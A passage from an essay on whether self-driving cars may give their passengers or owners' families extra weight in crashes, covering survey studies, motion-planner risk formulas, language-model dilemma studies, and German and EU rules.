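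These two experiments don't show whether people who imagine being pedestrians would just as readily sacrifice one pedestrian to save several passengers. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether they wanted to save the greater number or thought that people outside the car deserve special protection. A person who accepts Kauppinen's view of passengers' responsibility might sacrifice one passenger to save two pedestrians but refuse to do the reverse.

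The effect of perspective makes it hard to treat these answers as moral insight. People told to imagine sitting in the car disagree with people told to imagine standing in front of it about what the car should do, even though both groups know the same facts about the crash. The obvious explanation is self-interest, which the designers of a rule may need to plan for, but which gives them no reason to think the rule should favour either side.

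Experimenters could get closer to Harsanyi's test by telling participants that they are equally likely to be in either position. Comparing their answers with those of participants given realistic odds would show how much of the support for passenger priority comes from people who expect to benefit from it.

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reduced the Moral Machine's dilemma to one passenger and one pedestrian, with a countdown timer on the screen. Participants chose the outcome they thought it correct to program. The car killed the pedestrian if it stayed on course and the passenger if it swerved. As in Bonnefon and colleagues' one-for-one case, a participant who disliked swerving would have made the same choice as one who wanted to protect passengers.

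Considered answers are more relevant to a design decision than answers given under a time limit. The people who write crash rules have months to decide, and they can change their minds after talking to someone who disagrees. Timed answers are useful for studying snap judgements and may be a better guide to how a driver would behave.

*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), which compares scenarios told in the first person with scenarios told in the third, warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys because they may not fully reflect the real situation. The warning applies most strongly to purchases, since nobody in these experiments paid for a car or gave one up, and participants risked nothing by clicking on a picture in which they sacrificed themselves.

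### Certain deaths and small risks

In all these dilemmas, someone is certain to die and everyone knows who, which both research teams admit is unrealistic. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a car should avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, given that the car's passenger is more likely to survive than the motorcycle's rider. That question has the same structure as the standard case, but they didn't ask it in their surveys.

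Shariff has defended the relevance of the simpler dilemmas. He told Inside Science that a car's exact position on the road will usually seem to involve no ethical dilemma, but that over millions or billions of such situations, either more cyclists or more passengers will die. He calls this the "statistical trolley problem". The public's preferences about deaths that are certain may not apply to such small changes in risk. Many people who would refuse to ride in a car that might "sacrifice" them still drive a little further from the kerb when they pass a cyclist, without worrying about the small added risk to themselves.

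Researchers could measure a passenger weight, *w*, by varying the risks. They could set both the passenger's risk at the barrier and the pedestrian's risk at 0.30, then raise the pedestrian's until the participant wanted the car to take the barrier. Someone who switched at 0.45 would have *w* = 1.5, and someone who switched at 0.60 would have *w* = 2. The researchers could repeat this with the participant, a stranger or the participant's child in the car, and then with the child in the road. This would produce separate weights for passengers and for family, and show whether those weights are stable or change with the wording.

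This method is difficult to use because people are bad at thinking about probabilities. Describing a thousand similar crashes might help, since "about 450 pedestrians or about 300 passengers will die" is easier to grasp than 0.45 and 0.30. But it also puts participants in a regulator's position instead of an owner's. That can change their answers, as in Thoma's examples, so there may be no neutral way to ask the question.

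### From public opinion to a rule

Even if better surveys found that most people wanted cars to favour their passengers, that would not make it right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) uses the Moral Machine as its example of a common mistake, the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer what ought to be the case from what is the case. Adding up millions of people's preferences still shows only what those people prefer. Respondents may also have answered from personal desires or prejudices, and the totals do not separate those answers from the ones that came from a concern for justice.

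Visitors to the Moral Machine website tended to save executives over homeless people and athletes over large people. Anyone who argues that cars should follow public opinion about passengers needs to explain why they shouldn't also follow these preferences. If the explanation is that everyone's life has equal value, the decision rests on that principle rather than on public opinion, and the principle applies to passengers too.

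Awad and colleagues write that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. They argue for collecting data on these preferences on practical grounds, because even a rule that ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens disliked it so much that they stayed away from the cars. Ethicists and the public can disagree, for example, about children. The German ethics commission rejected distinctions based on age, whereas the public strongly prefers to save the young. The researchers say that a government may side with the commission, but it will then have to explain its choice and be ready for the anger when a car sacrifices a child.

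This reply is convincing but limited. Knowing what people will resist helps a government that has already decided what is right, just as knowing which treatments patients will refuse helps a doctor. But on this view, public opinion can only help or hinder a policy, and doesn't count as a reason for it. Himmelreich's political settlement would give opinion a larger role, but a survey is a poor substitute because its participants never hear the other side's reasons, and the pedestrian who would be harmed by a passenger's preference has no chance to object.

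The public also has no single preference on passenger priority for policy to follow. People in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys thought that cars should minimise deaths, which supports an impartial rule. But they were less keen to buy such a car, which supports letting firms sell other kinds, and they didn't want the government to decide. Politicians can therefore accurately cite whichever result supports the policy they already prefer.

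Participants' answers suggest which policies would meet the least resistance. Most objections arose when participants thought about themselves or their relatives dying in a regulated car. A rule about speed near crossings or distance from cyclists could move risk away from pedestrians without people having to imagine hitting a wall. Such a rule might pass with hardly any opposition, even though it could affect passengers' safety more than a crash rule they would have opposed.

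### People who have already ridden

When Bonnefon and colleagues asked people about buying self-driving cars in 2015, none were on sale. Many people have since ridden in driverless taxis, but unlike the imagined buyers, they pay by the trip, don't own the car and have no settings to choose. A robotaxi company could hardly give their families priority, since it doesn't know who their families are, so the only question that applies to them is how much the car should favour whoever is on board.

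Deng et al. (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, found that users of real services took their first ride mainly because of low cost, recommendations from people they knew and curiosity. This makes it less likely that the public studies the crash rule before getting in, but it doesn't refute the adoption argument. People who dread being sacrificed may have stayed away, and a study of users would miss them. The riders may also have assumed that any taxi would protect them.

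However, 67 per cent of the participants in Bonnefon and colleagues' first study expected that cars would be programmed to save the greater number. If today's riders expect the same, that expectation has not stopped them from riding. Researchers could ask riders what they think the car would do, and whether they would still have got in if they had expected something different. This would test the adoption argument far better than asking people to imagine buying a car.

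Recent surveys have included people who live alongside autonomous cars, but they cover adoption, safety and trust more than whom a car should save. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) combined online and on-site surveys in Wuhan, where autonomous taxis were already in full operation. The online survey collected 211 responses in March 2025. More than 80 per cent of respondents were between 20 and 39, and about 63 per cent had a university degree, so the sample was young and educated, like the Moral Machine's visitors. The survey also relied on stated preferences, meaning what people said they would choose.

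Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, used responses from more than 1,200 people to study how pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh see the cars being tested there. Studies of buyers and riders tend to miss this group, which includes people who will never pay for a ride but will meet the cars when they cross the street. Their consent matters at least as much as the buyers', and they can't withhold it by declining to buy. If researchers asked riders in Wuhan and cyclists in Pittsburgh the same question about passenger priority, the difference between their answers would be at least as useful to a regulator as the average.

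## Weights for passengers in driving software and in language models

A self-driving car's motion planner constantly deals with risks, mostly small ones, whereas surveys mostly ask about crashes in which somebody is certain to die. A typical planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds, predicts where other road users will go, scores each path and follows the one with the lowest score. If the car favours its passengers, it usually does so through the scoring.

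Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a simple formula for the expected harm of a path *X*, where *s*(*x*) is the severity of a possible outcome *x* and P(*x* | *X*) is its probability on that path:

*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) P(*x* | *X*)

Goodall imagines a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus corrects its course. Goodall writes that estimating the probability of each outcome is the most complex technical task, but the severity function is the hardest part morally because it has to put deaths, injuries and property damage on one scale. In this function, a passenger weight multiplies the severity of any harm to a passenger.

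This matters even without an emergency. When a car overtakes a cyclist, passing close endangers the cyclist, while passing wide endangers the car's passenger by bringing the car nearer to oncoming traffic. The risks in the table are invented, are given in deaths per million passes, and leave out the people in the oncoming cars.

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 2 |
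|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Pass wide | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

An impartial planner passes wide. With a passenger weight of *w*, passing close scores 4 + *w* and passing wide scores 1 + 3*w*, so the planner switches to passing close once *w* exceeds 1.5. For every million passes, three more cyclists and two fewer passengers then die. If a large fleet overtook cyclists a billion times a year, a weight of 2 would cause a thousand extra deaths a year, though no single pass would look like a moral dilemma. Krügel uses the term "continuous trolley problem" in discussing traffic risk.

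Real planners also count travel time and comfort, which can have the same effect as a passenger weight. If passing wide means waiting for a gap, and the planner treats that delay as equivalent to two deaths per million passes, the wide pass scores 6 and the car passes close even with *w* = 1, putting the passenger's time ahead of the cyclist's safety. Societies accept some trade of this kind whenever they set a speed limit above walking pace, but whether a car favours its passengers depends on these terms as well as on *w*.

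### Planners designed to share risk

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp designed the planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* to distribute risk fairly. It multiplies the probability of each collision by an estimate of the harm to each party, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ignores age and gender. The estimate comes from a statistical model of American crash reports and depends largely on how much the collision would change each party's speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kg. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The planner therefore estimates far more harm to the pedestrian than to the passenger, without giving the pedestrian extra moral weight.

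The planner then combines several principles:

- It adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of people, so that a lower total scores better.
- It adds a penalty for differences in risk between people.
- It adds a penalty for the worst harm that anyone could suffer on the path, however unlikely that harm is.
- It discounts the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.
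- It rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. With a limit of 2 per million for each person, the car in the example could not overtake at all and would stay behind the cyclist.

Passengers count the same as other road users, except under the responsibility principle. This principle assigns motorised road users a small share of responsibility however well they behave, because their mass and speed make traffic more dangerous. If the car's own passengers are included, a responsibility of 0.1 would remove a tenth of their risk from the total, so *w* = 0.9. This is a mild version of what Kauppinen argues for.

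Oddly, the penalty for inequality can favour a path that raises one person's risk and helps nobody. The scores below leave out responsibility and the penalty for the worst harm, which is the same for every path here if each could kill someone. In the cyclist example, passing close has an average risk of 2.5 and a difference of 3, so it scores 5.5 when the two principles have equal weight. Passing wide scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the planner chooses it. Suppose a third path, compared with passing close, leaves the cyclist's risk at 4 and raises the passenger's to 4 as well. Its average is 4 and its difference is zero, so it also scores 4, which ties with passing wide and beats passing close.

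Philosophers call this levelling down. With two people and equal weights on the average and equality, raising the passenger's risk lowers the score while the passenger is the safer of the two, so the passenger in effect has a negative weight. Giving equality less than half the weight of the average would prevent this in the two-person case. Paths that endanger a passenger without benefiting anyone may be rare in practice, but the example shows that a planner that treats people symmetrically can still choose badly.

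Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights only as an example and think society should settle the real ones. Besides the selfish planner, their simulations included a standard one that did not consider risk. They focused their comparison on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because nearly all the others were close to zero. Taking risk into account lowered it for everyone, and the ethical planner lowered it further for people outside the car while raising it only slightly for those inside.

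In the simulated crashes, harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and the selfish planner, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. So the ethical planner clearly reduced the risk it estimated, but it is less clear that it prevented injuries. The researchers also switched off the responsibility principle because the simulated road users could not react to the car, so the one part of the design that treats passengers differently remains untested.

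*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* criticises this planner for estimating every risk from the car's point of view. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, that driver doesn't know where the car is, even if the car's sensors have located the driver exactly. The paper's new planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's data about the other vehicle and once from what the other driver can probably tell about the car. An egoistic version minimises only the first risk, an altruistic version only the second, and a collective version their average, which is close to setting *w* at 1.

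The researchers tested the versions in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a motorway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version produced the highest total risk because it put the car in so much danger. At the junctions, where most of the scenarios took place, the collective version covered only about 1 per cent less distance than the egoistic one, so the passenger lost very little time.

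These percentages describe the planner's risk scores, not injuries. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict its movements. The car merged into a narrow gap between two vehicles when others could predict it well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

### Thresholds and rankings

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) treats partiality more explicitly. In its "ethical valence theory", everyone near the car has a claim on its behaviour, which is stronger the worse a collision would injure them. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect someone of that kind. A moral profile then determines how the car settles conflicts between its passengers and everybody else.

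Evans and colleagues think a passenger probably expects her car to favour her and her family, and that she would not accept a car that ignored those ties. They treat being the passenger as one relevant fact among several. But their sample ranking uses only age and type of road user. Young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young people in vehicles, old people in vehicles, adult pedestrians, and adults in vehicles. A passenger therefore ranks below a pedestrian of the same age group, and the ranking does not include family ties.

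Under one profile, "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to its passengers is severe. Under the other, "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. A risk usually counts as severe when the collision has about a one in ten chance of causing serious injury.

In the simulated scene, a car carrying a child and two adults can hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The table shows what it does at two speeds. The last two rows apply a weighted sum to the simulation's expected harms. Both the sum and the simulation count the car and its passengers as one party.

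| Rule | At 15 m/s (54 km/h) | At 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Pedestrian | Wall |
| Threshold egoism | Wall | Pedestrian |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 1 | Wall | Wall |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 2 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |

At the lower speed, the altruistic car protects the pedestrian and the egoistic car protects its passengers. At the higher speed, every option would seriously hurt someone, and the two profiles reverse. The altruistic car protects its passengers because the wall would seriously hurt them, and the egoistic car protects the pedestrian for the same reason. In the standard case, where the passenger has a 0.30 chance of dying at the barrier, the altruistic car would drive on, as would a car with *w* = 2.

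One can defend risk-averse altruism on Scheffler's grounds, since it requires passengers to accept moderate harm for others but not to give up their lives. The name is harder to defend, because a buyer who selected "altruism" would get a car that protected her in exactly the crashes where her life was at stake. With a fixed threshold, a slight increase in speed can also reverse whom the car protects, whereas a weighted sum takes into account how much worse one harm is than the other. The simulation illustrates these rules in one scene, with perfect knowledge of where everyone is, and was not designed to estimate how many people each rule would injure on real roads.

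A later paper, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), extends valences to ordinary driving. It starts from a planner that gave every collision the same cost, whoever the car hit. It then gives each road user a weight, which multiplies both the cost of hitting that person and the cost of getting close to them. A car that gave a cyclist a high weight would slow down or leave more room long before a crash was likely. The weight depends on how the cyclist's valence compares with the passengers', so a stronger claim for the passengers would bring the car closer to the cyclist.

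Evans and colleagues offer several formulas for unavoidable crashes, including a weighted sum of harms and a rule that reduces the largest weighted harm. Under the second rule, the car may never use the pavement, which is also Lawlor's view. They present these formulas as options for designers and report no simulation of them. To set the weights, they suggest choosing standard cases with the desired results and then finding the weights that produce those results. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* also aims to put society's preferences into a formula that a car can use to choose actions. Both approaches face the difficulties of asking the public what it wants.

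### Protecting whoever is worst off

Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an algorithm that uses no weights. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then chooses the action that self-interested people would agree to from a fair bargaining position. Leben assumes, as Rawls did, that they would use the maximin rule, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible.

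Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance. In each case, the others have a 0.99 chance. The algorithm picks the option with the higher minimum chance of survival, so the car stays in its lane. This results in 3.81 expected deaths, compared with 1.03 for swerving. If the pedestrians' chance were 0.01 and the passenger's were 0.05, the car would swerve.

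This algorithm is impartial, because swapping the people around would not change the rule. In this example, however, it makes the choice that a planner adding up expected harms would make only if *w* were above about 3.8. In the standard case it takes the barrier, since a 0.70 chance of survival is better than 0.55. Whether it helps or harms passengers depends on whether they or the people outside have the lowest chance of surviving. The probabilities are stipulated, so the example does not show how often either outcome would occur in traffic.

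Ties cause a further problem. If the worst survival chances under two actions are equal, the car disregards that number and compares the next worst. If it finds no difference, it chooses at random. Suppose the car must hit either one person or four others, and anyone hit would have a 0.05 chance of survival. Disregarding 0.05 leaves only 0.99, the chance for anyone not hit, on both sides, so the car chooses at random between hitting one person and hitting four. It would spare the four if it compared the second-worst-off person instead of the second-worst number.

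Keeling rejects Leben's algorithm. He accepts that survival is what Rawls called a primary good, something anyone needs whatever their plans, but doubts that a *probability* of survival is one. If it isn't, the people in the bargaining position are choosing between gambles, and they need a reason to be as cautious as maximin requires. Keeling also appeals to the Archimedean property, a standard axiom of decision theory on which a small enough chance of something terrible need not rule out an otherwise better option. Most people accept this whenever they cross a road to buy bread, which they could never do if they considered only the worst possible outcome.

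Leben can correctly reply that every rule produces some unwelcome results if a machine follows it consistently. But it is particularly unwelcome to accept 3.81 deaths instead of 1.03 for a difference of 0.04 in somebody's chance of survival.

Harm-based rules can also penalise people for protecting themselves. Evans and colleagues recall Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists and picks the one with a helmet, because he is more likely to live. Passengers can be penalised in the same way, because an impartial planner will steer into a barrier more often if the car's body is stronger. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that Leben's algorithm probably gives people little incentive to take fewer precautions, because such dilemmas are rare. That argument is weaker for planners that use harm estimates every time they overtake.

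### Weights that nobody chose

A car trained to drive from examples or by trial and error can behave as if it had a weight above 1 for its passengers, even though nobody programmed one.

A neural network that learns by imitating human drivers will pass cyclists too closely if those drivers do. Evans and colleagues report the worry that human behaviour makes poor training data because people are, among other things, selfish. However, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* cites evidence that human drivers accept some risk to themselves to benefit others, so the training data may be better than that worry suggests. The weight a network learns to give passengers therefore depends on whose driving it copies and where.

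In reinforcement learning, the software tries out actions in simulation and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. If every collision subtracts the same amount, scraping a wall at low speed lowers the reward as much as hitting a pedestrian, and the software does not learn to prefer the wall. Penalties for sharp braking, which passengers dislike, could also make the software less protective of pedestrians near crossings. If a company also adjusted its software in response to passengers' ratings, the changes would reflect passengers' discomfort but not the experience of cyclists whom the car had frightened.

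Researchers could test for a hidden weight by running the overtaking example in a simulator. They would keep the other risks fixed and raise *c*, the cyclist's risk from a close pass, until the car started passing wide. The two paths have equal scores when *c* + *w* = 1 + 3*w*, so *w* = (*c* − 1)/2. An impartial car would switch when *c* reached 3. A car that kept passing close until *c* reached 5 would have a weight of 2.

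A perception error could look like favouritism in this test. A car that estimated the cyclist's risk from a close pass at half its true value would switch only when *c* reached 6, and would seem to have a weight of 2.5 even if it valued everyone equally. The cyclist would be in the same danger as if the car did favour its passenger, but the remedy would be better perception rather than a different moral rule. Repeating the test without the delay would show whether the car was protecting the passenger or avoiding the delay.

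Another useful test is to compare how the car drives with and without a passenger. An empty car puts no occupant at risk by passing wide, so it should always leave the cyclist more room than an occupied car would. If it drives the same way in both cases, it is not responding to the passenger's safety. It may have copied a habit or be avoiding damage to its bodywork. Robotaxis make many trips empty, so this test would be relevant even to a company that openly favoured its passengers.

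### What a family weight would need

A family weight requires the planner to identify people, which a passenger weight does not. This is fairly easy inside the car, since the owner could say who is travelling. Outside, the car would have to recognise a particular child among the pedestrians within a fraction of a second, perhaps in the rain and from behind.

Even a very accurate recognition system would give most of the extra protection meant for the owner's child to strangers. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 100,000 pedestrians whose risk the car has to weigh is the owner's child, and that the system recognises her 99 per cent of the time but mistakes one stranger in a thousand for her. It would then produce about 100 false matches for each correct one, so about 99 per cent of the extra protection would go to strangers. For nine in ten matches to be correct, the system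 could mistake only about one stranger in a million for her.

A false match can harm someone. If the risks in the standard case were swapped, the car would steer its passenger into the barrier, with a 0.45 chance of dying, to spare a stranger a 0.30 chance. A missed match leaves the child no worse off than under an impartial rule, but the owner may have relied on the car to recognise her.

The child could carry a phone or tag that identified her to the car by radio. Evans and colleagues mention communication between vehicles and devices as a possible source of information for valences. Such a signal would reduce mistaken identities, but the car would still have to work out whether she was in the road or on the pavement. She might also lend the tag to a friend, and a stranger who copied its signal would get the same protection from all the family's cars.

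The two methods affect privacy differently. A camera that looks for one face has to examine everyone's, including those of strangers who never agreed to this and don't benefit from it. A tag avoids this but makes the child easier to track. Philosophical Disquisitions raises a similar concern about Leben's algorithm, which could account for people's remaining years of healthy life only if everyone carried a device that broadcast this information. Official codes that forbid weighting by personal features would also rule out some of these designs. None of the planners described above includes a family weight, and the overtaking example suggests that engineers might not need one, because a car that gives every cyclist enough room protects the owner's child without recognising her.

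### Language models and the Moral Machine

Researchers have also put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) compared answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all now several generations old, with those of human visitors to the website. The models' answers broadly matched the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from the human pattern in distinct ways. Where human preferences were mild, the models' answers tended to be more uncompromising.

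That last result matters for passengers because the human preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. But it may partly come from comparing one respondent with the average of many. An average can be weak because people have firm but opposite preferences, and any one of them, asked a thousand times, would have a preference of 1 in one direction or the other. A single model questioned repeatedly is more like one of those people than like the average, so its preference for pedestrians could look extreme without being stronger than an ordinary person's.

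Ahmad and Takemoto extended the approach to more models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) examines whether a model's choices change with the language of the question, on the hypothesis that its preferences will resemble those of people who speak that language. If a car used a model whose choices varied in this way, switching the display from German to Japanese could change whom the car protected, which a passenger would not expect.

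All three studies use the Moral Machine's framework, which sets passengers against pedestrians but leaves out relatives, so they can't show whether a model would favour a user's family. As with human preferences, a model's average choice between passengers and pedestrians can't be converted into a value of *w*.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler dilemma, adapted from Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, in which a car can swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. In early tests, the models often refused to answer because of their safety mechanisms. The paper acknowledges that safety training has already influenced commercial models such as GPT-4o, so their answers may partly reflect what a developer considered prudent for a chatbot to say. The dilemma also measures a passenger weight only roughly,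 since a model that chose to swerve could have any *w* below 10.

A better test would give models the overtaking example, with its small risks, and vary the numbers until the answer changed. To test for partiality towards users, researchers could say that the user is the passenger in one version, the cyclist in another, and neither in a third. To test for family priority, they could put the user's child in each role in turn. A model that always favoured the user would give different answers about the same situation depending on who asked, much as the human participants did when they imagined themselves in the car or in front of it.

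Even then, the model's answers would not show how a car using it would drive. A language model receives the cyclist's risk from the close pass as a figure, 4 deaths per million, whereas a moving car has to estimate it from camera images. If the model always recommended passing wide, a company could still connect it to a planner whose penalty for delay makes the car pass close. To find out how a car that uses a language model treats its passengers, researchers would have to run the whole system in a simulator or on a test track and measure how much room the car leaves the cyclist.

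## Laws, official codes and developers' written rules

Government rules for self-driving cars mostly cover sensors, testing and paperwork. Only a few sentences deal with whose safety a car may put first, but an authority can keep a car off the road if its software breaks them. Some of these texts bind manufacturers, while others are advice or still drafts.

### The German code and the German statute

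In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, led the commission, whose 14 members included philosophers, engineers, lawyers and theologians. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The rules are not legally binding by themselves, but the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Traffic Technology Today.

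One rule in the code forbids distinguishing between people by personal features when an accident is unavoidable. iMOVE Australia's summary of the code lists these features as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. The code also forbids those who create mobility risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

The ban on personal features has no effect in the standard case, because the car has no information about either person except their location. Whether the rule on uninvolved people applies depends on who counts as uninvolved. On a narrow reading, only people outside the car's path, such as someone on the pavement, are uninvolved. The rule then forbids swerving into a bystander, but it doesn't determine whether the car should hit the pedestrian in the road or the barrier.

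On a wider reading, a pedestrian is uninvolved wherever she stands, because the danger comes from vehicles. The car must steer into the barrier even if the risks are swapped, so that the passenger faces 0.45 and the pedestrian 0.30. This is stricter than Kauppinen's similar argument for shifting risk to users, because he adjusts for how responsible each person is. With four passengers, a flat ban would mean accepting 1.20 expected deaths at the barrier to avoid 0.45 on the road. A child in the back seat would also count as someone who generates risk, unless the ban made an exception for her. The contrast between people who generate risks and people who don't supports the wider reading, but the narrow one is much easier to apply.

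Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is binding. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. The law's accident-avoidance clause requires a vehicle to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and puts human life above other interests, such as property. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh those lives differently based on personal characteristics.

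The law therefore made the commission's ban on personal features binding but left out its rule about uninvolved people. The clause doesn't mention passengers either. A manufacturer that set *w* = 2 could argue that it had complied, since its cars would ignore personal characteristics and consider only who was on board. The duty to reduce harm counts against this argument, because driving on in the standard case causes more expected harm than steering into the barrier. But the manufacturer could reply that the duty describes the system's purpose and doesn't give a formula for choosing between victims.

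### Is being a passenger, or someone's child, a personal feature?

Being a passenger is hard to describe as a personal feature, because it lasts only for one trip, whereas people keep their age, gender and constitution when they leave the vehicle. A weight given to passengers applies to anyone riding in the vehicle.

It is less clear whether a list of bodily and mental features covers being the owner's child. Like a weight for age, a weight for family would apply to the girl whether she was in the back seat or on a pedestrian crossing. But it depends on her relation to someone else, so her mother's car would give her extra protection and a neighbour's car would not. A lawyer could argue that the list doesn't cover such relations.

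Article 3 of Germany's Basic Law forbids favouring or disfavouring anyone because of parentage, sex, race or religion, among other grounds. The article primarily restrains the state, so it doesn't stop a mother from favouring her daughter at home, but it shows that German law already counts descent among the personal characteristics that can't justify unequal treatment. Comeniusblog, a law faculty's blog, interprets the European Union's version of the ban as upholding the equal value of all human life, and extends it to "other personal attributes" beyond the obvious ones.

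Family priority therefore probably breaks these bans. Adding a close friend to the car's list may raise the same problem, even though friendship has nothing to do with descent. Software that gives extra weight to named people distinguishes them by identity, which seems at least as personal as age.

### European advice and European approval

An expert group advising the European Commission took a different approach in 2020. Its non-binding recommendations addressed dilemmas by looking at how a car distributes risk throughout its driving. The group also wanted cars to adapt to vulnerable road users to reduce their disadvantage. This has more to do with how much room a car leaves a cyclist than with the barrier, and it gives no reason to set *w* above 1 and no number for the standard case.

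The binding text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval, the process by which an authority certifies a vehicle's design before the vehicle goes on sale. As adopted, it covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between two points, and in automated valet parking. That can include a robotaxi confined to one city, but not a private car that drives itself anywhere. The regulation is still in force, though the European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The clauses on crashes date from 2022.

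The first of these clauses forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable. Under the second, protecting life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting life inside it. The table shows how each clause applies to different designs.

| Design | Clause on personal characteristics | Clause on life outside the vehicle |
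|---|---|---|
| Passenger priority | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Family priority, child in the car | Probably forbids it | Forbids it |
| Family priority, child in the road | Probably forbids it | Allows it |
| *w* below 1 for every passenger | Allows it | Allows it |

The second clause supports the view that being a passenger isn't a personal characteristic. If it were, the first clause would already forbid giving passengers priority in an unavoidable crash, and the second would add little.

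In the standard case, a car with *w* = 2 drives at the pedestrian although she faces the greater risk. That is hard to reconcile with the second clause, whether the passenger is a stranger or the owner's child. If the owner's child is in the road instead, a family-priority car and an impartial car both steer into the barrier, so the car's behaviour reveals a breach only if the two risks are swapped. The family-priority car then steers its passenger, a stranger, into the barrier to spare the child a smaller risk. The second clause doesn't protect him because he is inside the car. The first clause could protect him only if kinship is a personal characteristic.

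"Subordinated" seems better interpreted strictly, as forbidding any *w* above 1. A manufacturer might argue that it rules out only absolute priority, under which the car would protect its passenger however much harm this did to others. A small extra weight might then be lawful, such as the *w* = 1.1 that a carrier's loyalty could support. But in a near-tie, that weight would lead the car to protect its passenger when it should have protected the pedestrian, purely because she was outside, and "subordinated" most naturally describes that treatment.

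The second clause only prevents a car from giving its passengers more weight than other people, so it may give them less. A neighbouring provision limits this by requiring emergency manoeuvres to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to occupants and other road users. If *w* were 0.1, a car carrying nine passengers would drive them into a barrier to save one pedestrian facing the same risk, which would be hard to describe as minimising the risks to both groups.

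An approval authority could reasonably decide either way on whether a car that always brakes in its lane complies. Lawlor's rule would send the car straight on in the standard case, but the rule doesn't favour passengers, since it also leaves them in danger when a lorry approaches. The clause on life outside the vehicle seems to allow the car to go straight on. The duty to minimise risks seems not to, because it mentions evasive steering and hitting the barrier would carry a lower total risk.

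### Vulnerability and ordinary driving

The regulation also provides that a car's avoidance strategy "should" take account of how vulnerable the people involved are. A car can easily do this when it estimates more harm to a pedestrian than to someone inside a car, because being on foot isn't a personal characteristic. Frailty is harder to account for because it is a personal characteristic. Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians, and a collision has a 0.30 chance of killing the younger one and a 0.45 chance of killing the older one. Steering towards the younger person minimises expected deaths, but the car can only work that out by using age to estimate the risk.

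The car chose the young pedestrian because of his age, so he would hardly be satisfied with an explanation an engineer could give, that age changes only the estimated probability and not the weight. Ignoring age, as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does, is the safer way to comply, though it leads to some extra expected deaths.

Both crash clauses appear under the heading of emergency operation. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a clear day, the provisions on normal traffic apply. They require appropriate distances from other road users and give the highest priority to protecting human life, without specifying whose. A manufacturer could therefore claim that the ban on subordinating people outside the car doesn't cover a weighting in favour of passengers that only affects how close the car passes. This would be a serious gap, because most of the effect of such a weighting may come from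 ordinary driving. The better reading is that the priority on life includes the cyclist's, but the regulation would be clearer if the clause about people outside the car applied to all driving.

That phrase can't be taken entirely literally. All driving carries some risk, so a car that never accepted any danger to save time could not drive at all, and the same list includes avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic. Authorities have to decide how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given delay, and the regulation doesn't specify this.

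### How an authority would find out

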